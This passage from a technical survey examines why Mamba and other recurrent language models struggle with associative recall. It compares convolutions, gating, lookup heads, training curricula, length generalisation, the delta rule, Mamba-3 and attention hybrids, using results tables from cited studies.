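| The gate depends on | Induction task | Selective copying of 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 0.5% | 26.7% |
| The state | 83.6% | 9.0% |
| Both | 99.6% | 88.1% |

Selective copying favours a gate that depends on the token, because blanks have their own symbol. Adding a learned bias to the gates raised the copying scores to 76.5, 27.5 and 97.2 percent. But on the induction task, it cut the state-gated layer's average to 32.7 percent, with large differences between runs. The same layer reached 99.4 percent when the bias was added after training had begun, so the lower score reflects a difficulty in training.

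These comparisons used bare layers, with no convolution and no second layer to supply context. Gu and Dao's complete two-layer Mamba had already solved an induction task at a million tokens, so part of what the state provides here can also come from the rest of the network. In these designs, each state entry's gate depends only on that entry's previous value, plus the token in the combined version. This falls well short of comparing a stored name with the one the layer is reading.

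A state-dependent gate also rules out the ordinary parallel scan, which needs every decay factor in advance. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, get around this with Newton's method. The program guesses all the states at once, replaces the update with a linear approximation around those guesses, solves that with a scan, and repeats. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested. With this method they trained versions of two classical recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, at about 7 billion parameters:

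| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| LSTM version | 9.16 |
| GRU version | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

Gates that depend on the state are therefore practical at the size of the models in the phone-book study, though models that use them have somewhat higher perplexity than Mamba-2. The main evaluations in *ParaRNN* don't include query-first lookup, so it remains unknown whether such gates would pick out the wanted number in earlier layers.

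## Checking the convolution, the heads and the training

A Mamba model can give the wrong digit for B even when its gates work well and its state keeps old content, because any of several other steps can fail. Some part of the network has to attach the B to the 3 before the state can store "B 3". When B appears again, some part has to look up the pair and pass the digit on. Training has to produce weights that do both, and those weights have to keep working on texts longer than the training texts.

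### How the convolution pairs a key with its value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, located the pairing step by damaging an input and then repairing it at one point inside the model. (Aryaman Arora, the lead author, is not the Arora of *Zoology*.) With the running example, the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on "A 6 B 3 C 7 B" and save its internal vectors.
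2. Run it on a copy in which another letter replaces the first B. The model now has no pair to match and usually fails.
3. Run the damaged copy again, but at one token replace the vector entering the second layer with the saved one.
4. If the right answer returns, the saved vector contained the missing information.

If the repair works at the 3, the first layer had already attached the B to the 3, as an induction head does. If it works at the final B, the first layer had already fetched the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for models of width 256, with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192:

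| | Intact | Damaged | Repaired at the value | Repaired at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

Mamba does the task in its first layer, whereas attention needs two. Arora, Rathi and colleagues applied the repair to the output of the short convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the token after the pair, which is the C in "B 3 C". At the C, the convolution's window holds both the B and the 3, so the layer can write them into the state together. Mamba failed to learn the task without a convolution, or with one that covered only the current token. Koren and colleagues likewise saw performance drop to the level of guessing when they removed the convolution.

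In ordinary text, related words are often further apart. "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" should continue with "John", but the distance between the two words could easily vary. Arora, Rathi and colleagues built a second task, associative treecall, in which an artificial grammar generates pairs at varying distances. Mamba with its convolution again mostly retrieved the answer within a single layer. Without the convolution, Mamba still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 percent at width 256, and the repair now worked at the value. The model had learned to attach the key to the value in one layer and look it up in the next, as attention does. The score somewhat overstates the model's recall, because the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others and a model can memorise those. Even so, the result shows that the recurrence can pair keys with values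 when the convolution is missing.

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba can also solve MQAR without the convolution. Their one-layer Mamba scored 99 percent with it and 98 percent without it. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and almost perfect at a few, so a coarse search can easily miss the rates that work. Attention succeeded over a much wider range. The convolution can still make a large difference, since adding it to a one-layer attention model raised accuracy from 2 to 99 percent.

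Learning rates alone may not explain the disagreement, because Arora, Rathi and colleagues also tried a wide range of them and their Mamba still failed without a convolution. The amount of training also differed. They scored one answer per string and made 16 passes over 100,000 training strings, while Okpekpe and Orvieto scored several answers per string and made 50 passes over about as many strings. The extra training may have helped Okpekpe and Orvieto's models learn the harder solution, but neither study isolates its effect.

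### The convolution at equal state size

Boesch and Wee switched the convolution on and off while keeping everything else fixed. Their one-layer models had a state of 1,024 numbers and had to recall 32 pairs. The convolution adds about 500 parameters to a model of 29,000 and leaves the size of the state unchanged. They tested a Mamba-2 layer and Gated DeltaNet, which combines DeltaNet's replacement of old values with a decay gate:

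| | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, shared learning rate | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| Mamba-2, best learning rate | 17.2% | not retuned |
| Gated DeltaNet, shared learning rate | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet, best learning rate | 87.0% | 99.9% |

Tuning the learning rate shrinks Gated DeltaNet's gain from the convolution from 47 points to about 13, which supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's argument in the case of that design. Tuning changes little for Mamba-2. At its best learning rate, the model without a convolution still scores 42 points below the untuned version with one.

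The Mamba-2 in this table is a simple reimplementation that trains worse than the official program, which scored 86.7 percent at the shared learning rate. Boesch and Wee ran the official program only with its convolution, so the exact size of the gain for a standard Mamba-2 is uncertain. They also tried learning rates spanning only a factor of ten, so a narrow window of good rates could lie outside that range.

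The convolution also changes how much the update rule matters. In a layer based on RWKV-7, Boesch and Wee switched on a rule that removes a key's old content before writing the new. The rule raised recall from 39.0 to 65.3 percent without a convolution, but only from 95.8 to 99.2 percent with one. A comparison between Mamba and a recurrent layer that lacks a convolution may therefore mostly reflect the effect of the missing convolution.

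Together, these experiments suggest that recall doesn't strictly require a convolution, but that small models learn it far more reliably with one. Mamba and Mamba-2 include a convolution, and Mamba-3 drops it. For a released Mamba or Mamba-2 model, it is more useful to ask which tokens the convolution can reach. A window of four tokens can't cover a long name and the number after it, and in some versions of Mamba-2 the convolution doesn't feed the write vector at all. A simple test is to insert a few neutral words between each key and its value. If recall collapses once the gap is wider than the window, the model depends on the convolution to pair keys with values.

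### A few heads that do the lookup

Large models trained on ordinary text seem to split the work between layers. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how they answer MMLU questions in the format that asks for a letter. They found two kinds of head working together:

- A gather head collects the content of each option, such as "B. Access Point", into the last token of its line.
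- An aggregate head in a later layer reads those four summaries from the end of the prompt and gives the most weight to the right one.

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the top of Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, until its MMLU score suddenly dropped. They kept the smallest version that still worked and removed all but one head from each of its last two layers. The resulting model scored 66 percent. Removing either of the two remaining heads lowered the score to about 25 percent, no better than guessing, but the model's average on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39 percent. Both heads were therefore essential for finding the letter of the right answer, but had almost no effect on the model's general knowledge.

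Bick and colleagues used the same method to find gather and aggregate heads in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. When they restricted these heads to exactly the pattern described above, the models kept their MMLU accuracy.

The Mamba versions of these heads are less precise. In the weights $w_{t,s}$ that express a Mamba layer as attention, two neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same retention, so the layer has to separate them mainly by their write vectors. It also has no softmax to sharpen small differences in score. In the measured patterns, the aggregate heads gave weight to both the right summary token and its neighbours. The cut-down Llama kept 98 percent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95 percent and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to keep 86 percent.

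A swap experiment measured what this costs. Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the matching Llama layer, then assembled the layers into a model:

| Model | MMLU |
|---|---|
| All Mamba-2 layers | 33% |
| One attention head restored in layer 17 | 44% |
| Two attention heads restored in layer 17 | 50% |
| Original Llama | 67% |

Two of Llama's 1,024 heads thus close half the gap. Restoring any other single layer helped little or lowered the score. But the 33 percent score makes the problem look worse than it is, because nobody had trained the assembled layers to work together. The finished Llamba-8B scores 60.7 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for Llama in the same evaluation.

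Hybrid models give similar evidence. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from aggregating in Zamba2-7B, which consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers with some attention, its MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while its general knowledge score stayed at about 70 percent. The Mamba-2 layers were all still working but couldn't take over the lookup.

Disabling lookup heads lowers accuracy less in pure Mamba-2 models than in Transformers. Disabling 20 cut Llama-8B's MMLU score from 68.1 to 38.1 percent, while disabling 30 in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model, cut its score only from 60.7 to 58.1. Bick and colleagues conclude that Llamba spreads lookup over many weak heads, while the Transformer concentrates it in a few strong ones. Other results from the same experiment fit this conclusion less well. Llamba-8B's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose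 by 82 percent, and disabling only ten heads cut the smaller Llamba-3B's MMLU score by almost a fifth.

This two-layer mechanism seems to contradict the finding that Mamba pairs and retrieves in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, because the one-layer result comes from shallow networks trained on artificial strings. Item length may also matter. A letter and a digit fit inside the convolution's window, but a multiple-choice option often doesn't, so a lower layer has to summarise it first.

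Someone with a pretrained model can check for this problem by asking it the same multiple-choice questions in two formats. If the model ranks full answers well but fails when it has to name a letter, as the early Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues did, weak lookup heads are a likely cause. Testing the model on a list of random pairs while disabling one head at a time then shows which heads matter.

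### Training that never reaches a solution

A design that can recall may still fail because training doesn't find the right weights. On a copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto showed that the shape of the network can decide this:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150M | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80M | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150M | 16% |
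| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150M | 100% |

If all the Mamba models had the same N, the deep one had about 45 percent more total state than the wide one, yet it copied far worse. A comparison that gives Mamba extra layers to match a Transformer's parameter count can therefore understate how well Mamba can recall.

The training examples matter too. In Boesch and Wee's tests, models that could recall 32 pairs on MQAR did no better than guessing on the haystack task, where a question follows four pairs and a run of distractors. A full state would have made accuracy fall gradually instead, as it did for their Mamba-2 on MQAR, from 100 percent with 8 pairs to 76 percent with 16 and 64 percent with 32.

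Their explanation is that the training signal was too thin. The layer had to learn to store the four pairs and ignore everything after them, but each string was scored on a single token at the very end. The remedy was to vary the distance. In each training batch, the gap between the pairs and the question was a random length between zero and the maximum, while the test always used the maximum. Short gaps are easy to learn, and the model can extend what it learns there to longer ones. These are the results for texts of 64 tokens, where a run counts as successful if it scores above 80 percent:

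| Gap in training | Scored answers per string | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Always the maximum | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| Varied | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| Varied | 4 | 6 of 10 |

Several successful runs scored 100 percent with the same architecture that had been at chance, so the failure was in training, at least at this length. The success rates are rough. Boesch and Wee emphasise the rise from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10, but the number of scored answers also differs between those two rows. With four scored answers in both cases, the rise is from 1 in 10 to 6 in 10, which falls just short of ordinary statistical significance (p = 0.06).

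Longer texts needed a more careful schedule. In a harder version of the task, the distractors reused the real keys with new values, and the first pairing was correct. At 256 tokens, random gaps failed in all nine runs, but a schedule that slowly raised the maximum gap succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, this schedule failed in all six runs because the gap grew faster than the models learned. Boesch and Wee then raised the gap only while the model's recent accuracy stayed above 60 percent, and all six runs succeeded.

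These models are very small, with two layers and widths of 32 or 128. The curriculum experiments used Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, mostly in a version that reads the text in both directions, so they don't show how often Mamba-2 would succeed. A forward-only version succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. Boesch and Wee also summarise a companion study of recurrent models converted from Transformers, in which the accuracy-based schedule worked in all three runs at 1.7 billion parameters and in two of three at 8 billion. However, every converted model that solved the task fell to chance on tokens outside the range used in training, because it had learned to pair particular symbols rather than to recall in general.

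### Texts longer than any in training

A recurrent layer can process text of any length, but the rest of the network may not work well with the states it produces. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that this is why recurrent models often get worse beyond their training length. Training normally starts every text from an empty state and stops after a set number of tokens, such as 2,048, so the model is trained only on states that 2,048 tokens or fewer can produce. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

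The model fails because its states are unlike those in its training. Large values alone don't cause the failure, since a repaired version of the model had an even larger state at most positions and worked well. More training on short texts can make the failure worse. A Mamba-2 with 85 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on longer texts only after about 13 billion tokens of training.

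In this failure, unlike ordinary forgetting, old material interferes with the model's use of recent text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's next-token prediction after a full text with its prediction after the same text without its beginning. Distant tokens should normally make little difference, but when a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 ran on 8,192 tokens, four times its training length, the first tokens still changed the prediction a great deal.

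Earlier repairs limited how much context builds up in the state. According to Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, DeciMamba (2024) skips some tokens in the state update, and work on "state collapse" in the same year forced the model to forget old context. That work linked the failure to a state too large for the training length. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu et al. (2025) later rescaled the decay rates, A, of trained models, and they report that this can help greatly where adjusting Δ fails. In Mamba's update, rescaling A changes only the decay, while rescaling Δ also changes how strongly each token is written.

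Buitrago Ruiz and Gu changed the training instead. They started some texts from the final state of another text, so that the model trained on states it would reach later. In another version, they cut a long text into pieces and passed the state from one piece to the next. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1 percent of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token texts kept their prediction quality up to 128,000 tokens. Prediction quality is weak evidence of recall, but the models also improved at copying and at finding a hidden passkey in long texts.

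Results on images also suggest that training length matters. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) found that Mamba's performance on longer sequences depended mainly on the length of its training sequences. The number of state dimensions had no visible effect, which is evidence against the idea that an oversized state causes failures on longer sequences.

General training settings matter as well. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, treat the failure as a form of overfitting to the training length. They found that weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, can make it worse. (It has nothing to do with the decay of the state.) Dropout, which randomly blanks some of the numbers inside the network during training, helped when they applied it just before each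 layer's input projection. They continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on half a billion tokens and tested it on a single needle and on RULER:

| | Needle, 8K tokens | Needle, 16K | Needle, 32K | RULER, 2K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 | 38.3 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| More training, weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.0 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| More training, dropout | 100 | 100 | 22.8 | 48.9 | 18.0 | 13.7 |
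| More training, adjusted dropout | 100 | 100 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

The adjusted version also keeps the spread of the values the same in training and in use. Both kinds of dropout restored retrieval of the needle at 16,000 tokens without changing the state's size. RULER scores stayed low, probably because many of its tasks require storing more than one item, and handling long texts better doesn't let the state hold more.

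Transformers have this problem too, sometimes more severely. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares models that generate text in blocks and were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At twice that length, Mamba found 76 percent of needles and attention found 12 percent. At 16 times the training length, Mamba found 22 percent and attention found none. As with Gu and Dao's induction test, these results don't show that Mamba has the better memory.

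A test can separate this problem from decay by placing a fact shortly before the question and lengthening only the text that precedes the fact. The distance between the fact and the question stays the same, so decay after the fact can't explain a drop in recall. If recall fails soon after the text passes the training length, the unfamiliar state is the likelier cause.

### Matching symptoms to causes

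Several causes can act at once, so each row gives the first explanation to check.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls gradually as the number of stored pairs grows | Too little usable state | Repeat with a larger state, or with the question first |
| Accuracy falls as one fact moves further from the question, with the load unchanged | Decay | Record Δ and compute the retention |
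| Accuracy is near chance everywhere, even with few pairs in a short text | Training didn't find a solution | Retrain with several learning rates and seeds, and with varied distances |
| Some training runs succeed and others fail completely | Unstable training | Count successful runs, and raise the difficulty only as accuracy allows |
| Errors remain with the question first, but a marker before the wanted entry helps | Gates that recognise the entry too late | Swap in the gate values from the marked prompt |
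| Recall works for adjacent pairs but fails when a few words separate key and value | Pairing that depends on the convolution | Vary the gap around the width of the convolution |
| The model ranks full answers well but can't name the right letter | Weak gather or aggregate heads | Disable heads one at a time on a list of random pairs |
| Even recent facts are lost once the text exceeds the training length | Unfamiliar states | Lengthen only the text before the fact, or continue training from passed-on states |

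## Choosing a remedy

Remedies for poor recall range from rewording the prompt to training a new model. The easiest one that would work depends on which fault the tests revealed.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New values pile up on old ones | Delta rule | A different layer, so new training |
| Too little usable state | Larger state, or several writes per token | Slower generation, or slower training |
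| Decay | Weaker starting decay, or entries that never fade | New training |
| Training that never finds a solution | Varied distances between fact and question | New training |
| A question that comes after the text | Question first, or the text twice | Another reading of the text |
| Many exact lookups | A few attention layers | A cache that grows with the text |

### Replacing an old value

Suppose a log contains "B 3" and later "B 5", because a setting has changed. Plain linear attention adds the 5 to the 3. Mamba-2 can fade the 3 first, but its gate fades everything else in the same head too. The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention in 2021, removes only what the state holds under B. It looks up the value that the state returns for the new key, then writes the difference between that and the new value:

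$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token, and the key $k_t$ has length one. Multiplying out gives the form that Boesch and Wee use, in which a factor $E_t$ acts on the old state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad E_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The factor erases the state along the direction of the key and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. Take a state of two numbers, with the key (1,0) for A and (0,1) for B. After "A 6 B 3" it is (6, 3). Here is what "B 5" does to it if each layer writes the 5 at full strength:

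| | Linear attention | Mamba-2, decay factor 0.1 | Delta rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state | (6, 8) | (0.6, 5.3) | (6, 5) |
| Answer for B | 8 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Answer for A | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |

Real keys overlap, so although the delta rule always corrects the value for the key it has just written, it also changes the values returned for similar keys. For example, if B's key is instead (0.6, 0.8), the state after "A 6" is (6, 0), and looking up B returns 3.6 even though the layer has stored nothing for B. At "B 3", the delta rule therefore writes 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 along B's key, which gives (5.64, −0.48). At "B 5", the lookup returns 3, so the rule adds 2 along B's key, which gives (6.84, 1.12). B now returns exactly 5, but A returns 6.84 instead of 6. Linear attention with the same keys would return 11.6 for B and 10.8 for A.

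The delta rule alone can't clear out old material unless new values arrive for the same keys. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor $\alpha_t$ for this:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

With perpendicular keys and a factor of 0.9, the state after "B 5" would be (5.4, 5). A still fades a little, but the layer no longer has to erase A to replace B. Kimi Linear, a hybrid model from 2025, refines this by using a separate decay factor for each key channel instead of one per head. Factors of 1 and 0.5 would leave A's entry unchanged and halve B's.

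The extra step takes little time. *Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that a Gated DeltaNet model took 36.4 seconds to process 4,096 tokens and generate another 4,096, compared with 37.2 seconds for Mamba-2.

How much the delta rule improves recall depends on the rest of the layer. In an RWKV-7 layer, Boesch and Wee measured a gain of 26 points without a short convolution and about 3 points with one. When they also tuned the learning rate, recall was 100 percent with the rule and 99.7 percent without it. They found no reliable difference between the delta-rule layer without a convolution (65.3 percent) and a Mamba-2 layer with one (59.2 percent).

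These tests understate the rule's usefulness for changing facts because no key in the lists gets a second value. Koren and colleagues' single linear layer could only guess between old and new values, a case the rule handles. But the rule treats the latest value as correct, so if a text repeats B with false values after the true one, the layer has to keep $\beta_t$ near zero at every repeat to preserve the true one.

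### What Mamba-3 changes

Lahoti and colleagues published Mamba-3 in March 2026 with three changes to the update. The first adds a term for the previous token:

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,\big[\lambda_t\,m_t + (1-\lambda_t)\,\alpha_t\,m_{t-1}\big]$$

Here $m_t = B_t x_t$ is the content that the token adds to the state, $\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}$ is the usual decay factor, and $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. If $\lambda_t$ is 1, the term with $m_{t-1}$ vanishes and the update is the same as Mamba-2's. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.5, the gate $\Delta_t$ is 0.1 and $A_t$ is −1, the current input is added with weight 0.05 and the previous input gets an additional weight of 0.045.

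The term comes from the differential equation behind the layer. Mamba-2 approximates the input over a step by its value at the end of the step, while Mamba-3 averages the values at both ends. The average is more accurate if $\lambda_t$ stays close to one half. But trained models do better without that restriction, so numerical accuracy is probably not why the change helps.

The new term acts like a convolution over two tokens, and Mamba-3 drops the separate short convolution. It also adds learned constants (biases) to the write and read vectors. In models with 440 million parameters, perplexity was 16.68 without the new term or the biases, 16.49 with the new term alone and 15.72 with both. Restoring the short convolution to the model with both raised perplexity slightly, to 15.85.

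*Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that leaving out the convolution did no harm on needle tests but made MQAR somewhat harder to train. It does not study the mechanism, but the formulas suggest a reason. When a convolution feeds both the input and the write vector, one write can combine a digit's content with the address of the letter before it. Mamba-3's extra term repeats the previous token's content under that token's own address, so it never forms this combination. The network then has to link the letter to the digit another way, perhaps in a lower layer. Rochau's results on long, similar keys fit this explanation, since Mamba-3 reached 74 percent in one run and failed in most others.

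The second change makes the state complex-valued. Mamba-2's decay factors can only shrink what the state holds, whereas Mamba-3 can also rotate it. The layer treats each pair of state entries as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token. This lets it determine, for example, whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The point starts at (1, 0), rotates half a circle at every 1 and stays where it is at every 0. After 1, 0, 1, 1 it is at (−1, 0), which means the number of ones is odd.

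Mamba-3 scored 100 percent on this task and Mamba-2 scored 0.9 percent, on a scale where guessing scores about zero. Without the rotation, Mamba-3 scored 2.3 percent. A version of Gated DeltaNet that allows negative factors also scored 100 percent. The ability matters for text in which each event changes a condition, such as a switch being repeatedly flipped, but it does not give the state room for more pairs.

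The third change, the multi-input form, lets each token write to the state several times at once:

$$H_t = \alpha_t H_{t-1} + \Delta_t \sum_{r=1}^{R} x_t^{(r)} \big(B_t^{(r)}\big)^\top$$

This leaves out the extra term for simplicity. Lahoti and colleagues use R = 4, so each token makes four writes, each with its own write vector, and the layer makes four reads. The state stays the same size. Memory traffic limits generation speed, so the extra arithmetic adds little time. One update took 0.179 milliseconds with four writes and 0.156 with one, compared with 0.203 for Mamba-2. Training slows down more because the GPU is already busy, and Lahoti and colleagues put the slowdown of their training program at about a factor of two.

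With four writes, Mamba-3 matched Mamba-2's perplexity using half the state size, 64 instead of 128. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as the same performance at half the latency, but they measured 0.137 milliseconds against 0.203, a saving of about a third. Equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equal recall, so any decision to halve the state also needs a recall test.

### Mamba-3's recall scores

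For a direct comparison, Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens. They then tested six tasks based on real documents, also cut to 2,048 tokens. SWDE and FDA require the model to extract facts from documents, and the others are question-answering tasks. All scores are percentages, and the last column is their plain average:

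| | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 67.5 | 31.7 | 26.4 | 46.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 40.0 | 63.5 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 35.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 35.2 |
| Mamba-3, one write | 28.5 | 23.4 | 40.1 | 64.5 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 35.1 |
| Mamba-3, four writes | 36.3 | 29.3 | 41.7 | 64.5 | 26.2 | 26.3 | 37.4 |

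Mamba-3 with a single write per token does no better than Mamba-2 on average. The multi-input form adds about two points, mostly from SWDE and FDA, but still gets only half the Transformer's score on FDA. The delta rule makes little difference here, as Gated DeltaNet's row shows. Each row describes one trained model, so gaps of about a point may be due to chance.

Mamba-3 gains more on needle tests, especially beyond the training length. The columns give the three needle tasks, from easiest to hardest, at the training length and at twice that length:

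| | Easy, 2,048 | Easy, 4,096 | Medium, 2,048 | Medium, 4,096 | Hard, 2,048 | Hard, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 49.8 | 68.4 | 34.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.6 | 62.0 | 53.8 | 11.8 | 87.4 | 13.4 |
| Mamba-3, one write | 100 | 88.2 | 95.4 | 50.6 | 81.4 | 34.2 |
| Mamba-3, four writes | 100 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 40.4 | 84.4 | 25.6 |

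The Transformer probably scores zero because its position scheme was not trained on such distances. No recurrent model is best on every test. Mamba-2 is the best of them on the hard needle test at 2,048 tokens but the worst at 4,096, and using four writes per token improves results on some needle tests and worsens them on others.

A user can't yet simply switch to a large Mamba-3. In October 2026, *Beyond State Capacity* reported no known checkpoints beyond the small research models that Mamba-3's developers had released.

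### Putting the question first, or reading twice

If a model can't be retrained, changing the prompt may still improve its recall. Putting the question first lets the gates, in principle, favour the answer when the model reads it. If the question has to come last, the whole prompt can be given twice, as in "A 6 B 3 C 7, B? A 6 B 3 C 7, B?" The state then already contains the question during the second reading. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues proposed repeating the prompt in 2024 and reported an average gain of about 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks.

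According to the timings in *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a second reading doubles a Mamba-2 model's reading time, which is already longer than a comparable Transformer's on short texts. Repeating the text therefore makes sense mainly when the text is long or when only a recurrent model fits in memory.

Later phone-book tests in *Beyond State Capacity* showed that a prompt can put the question into the state but can't make the early layers' gates respond to it. Marking the wanted entry helps, but a program that can find the entry to mark it could instead give the model only that entry.

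Boesch and Wee tested whether small models learn to benefit from reading the question before the list. One version of their model has a second stream that reads the text backwards, so it reaches the question first. Distractors in the text reused the list's keys with false values. This version solved the task in 3 of 10 runs, against 1 of 10 for the forward-only version, a difference well within chance. With a better training schedule, 9 of 10 runs succeeded and the two versions did equally well, so seeing the question early gave no measurable advantage, at least with four pairs to store.

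Rereading also takes more computation as questions accumulate. Answering a hundred separate questions about a 100,000-token log requires reading ten million tokens. A prompt could list all the questions at the start, but then the model has to search for a hundred keys at once. Blouir and colleagues' models retrieved single numbers perfectly but became less accurate when they had to retrieve up to 32 for one prompt.

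### How a few attention layers restore lookup

A hybrid model keeps most of its recurrent layers and adds a few attention layers, which can search the whole text after the question arrives. The recurrent layers can prepare the text for this search. In "B 3", for example, a convolution can mix the letter into the digit's vector, and an attention layer above can find that vector when B returns. Adding a convolution to Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer attention model raised its score on MQAR from 2 to 99 percent, which shows how well the two can work together.

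Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in three trained hybrids to see what the recurrent layers could do alone. The models were Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has Mamba layers and one attention layer in every eight, and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which uses another kind of gated recurrence. Each model answered 100 needle-in-a-haystack prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the needle at ten depths. With all attention heads disabled, all three models scored zero, and repeating the text and the question did not restore recall.

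Most of the heads turned out to be unnecessary for this task. Michalak and Abreu ranked them by how sharply they focus on a few tokens and kept only the most focused. With 5 of 32 heads left in each attention layer, Jamba still found nearly every needle. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, it lost about 6 points, but it lost about 42 when they removed the rest. (Their abstract says the reduced model keeps 84 percent of its MMLU performance. That can't be squared with those two losses, because a 6-point drop of 16 percent would imply a starting score below 42.)

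Another test changed the attention weights in the smaller RecurrentGemma while it wrote its answer. Hiding the needle's tokens cut accuracy from 50.3 to 3.7 percent, while hiding everything except the needle raised it to 85.7 percent. Giving all the needle's tokens the same weight also cut accuracy to 3.7 percent, so the pattern of weights across those tokens matters too.

Michalak and Abreu's experiments support the claim that these hybrid models can't retrieve without attention, but not their broader conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Those layers trained alongside attention, so training put little pressure on them to learn lookup, and pure Mamba models do find single needles. Disabling a head also disturbs the vectors that reach every later layer, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge. The reverse experiment does support their conclusion, however. When Yu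 and colleagues erased the recurrent states of two other hybrids, needle accuracy hardly changed.

### How much attention a hybrid needs

In 2024 Waleffe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with attention in about 7 percent of its layers, and it beat their Transformer on all 12 common benchmarks. A small share of attention layers also worked best in *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025), where a converted Llama 3 8B had its highest average recall with full attention in four layers, or one in eight. Its other layers were not Mamba layers, so the best share for Mamba may differ.

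Lahoti and colleagues built hybrids with one attention layer for every five recurrent ones, using the same data and model size as in their other comparison:

| Recurrent layer in the hybrid | SWDE | FDA | Average of six document tasks | Hard needle, 2,048 | Hard needle, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Transformer) | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 54.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 96.2 | 24.0 |
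| Mamba-2 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 0 |
| Mamba-3 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 49.4 | 100 | 8.8 |
| Mamba-3 with extra normalisation | 58.6 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 97.2 | 56.8 |

Adding attention raised Mamba-2's average on the document tasks from 35.2 to 50.4 percent. No change to the update produces a gain nearly as large. With attention, the choice of recurrent layer matters much less, and the older Mamba-2 has the highest average. The last row adds a step that rescales the layer's output before the output gate. This step greatly improves needle retrieval in contexts longer than the training length but lowers the FDA score by more than 13 points. Lahoti and colleagues call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive, and they expect future language models to use recurrent layers mostly alongside attention.

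### Large hybrids and their memory

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is a full-scale example of this. Despite the 3 in the name, its recurrent layers are Mamba-2 rather than Mamba-3, according to NVIDIA's overview of the family (NVIDIA, 2025). The model card for Ultra, the largest model, also classes it as a Mamba-2 hybrid (NVIDIA, 2026).

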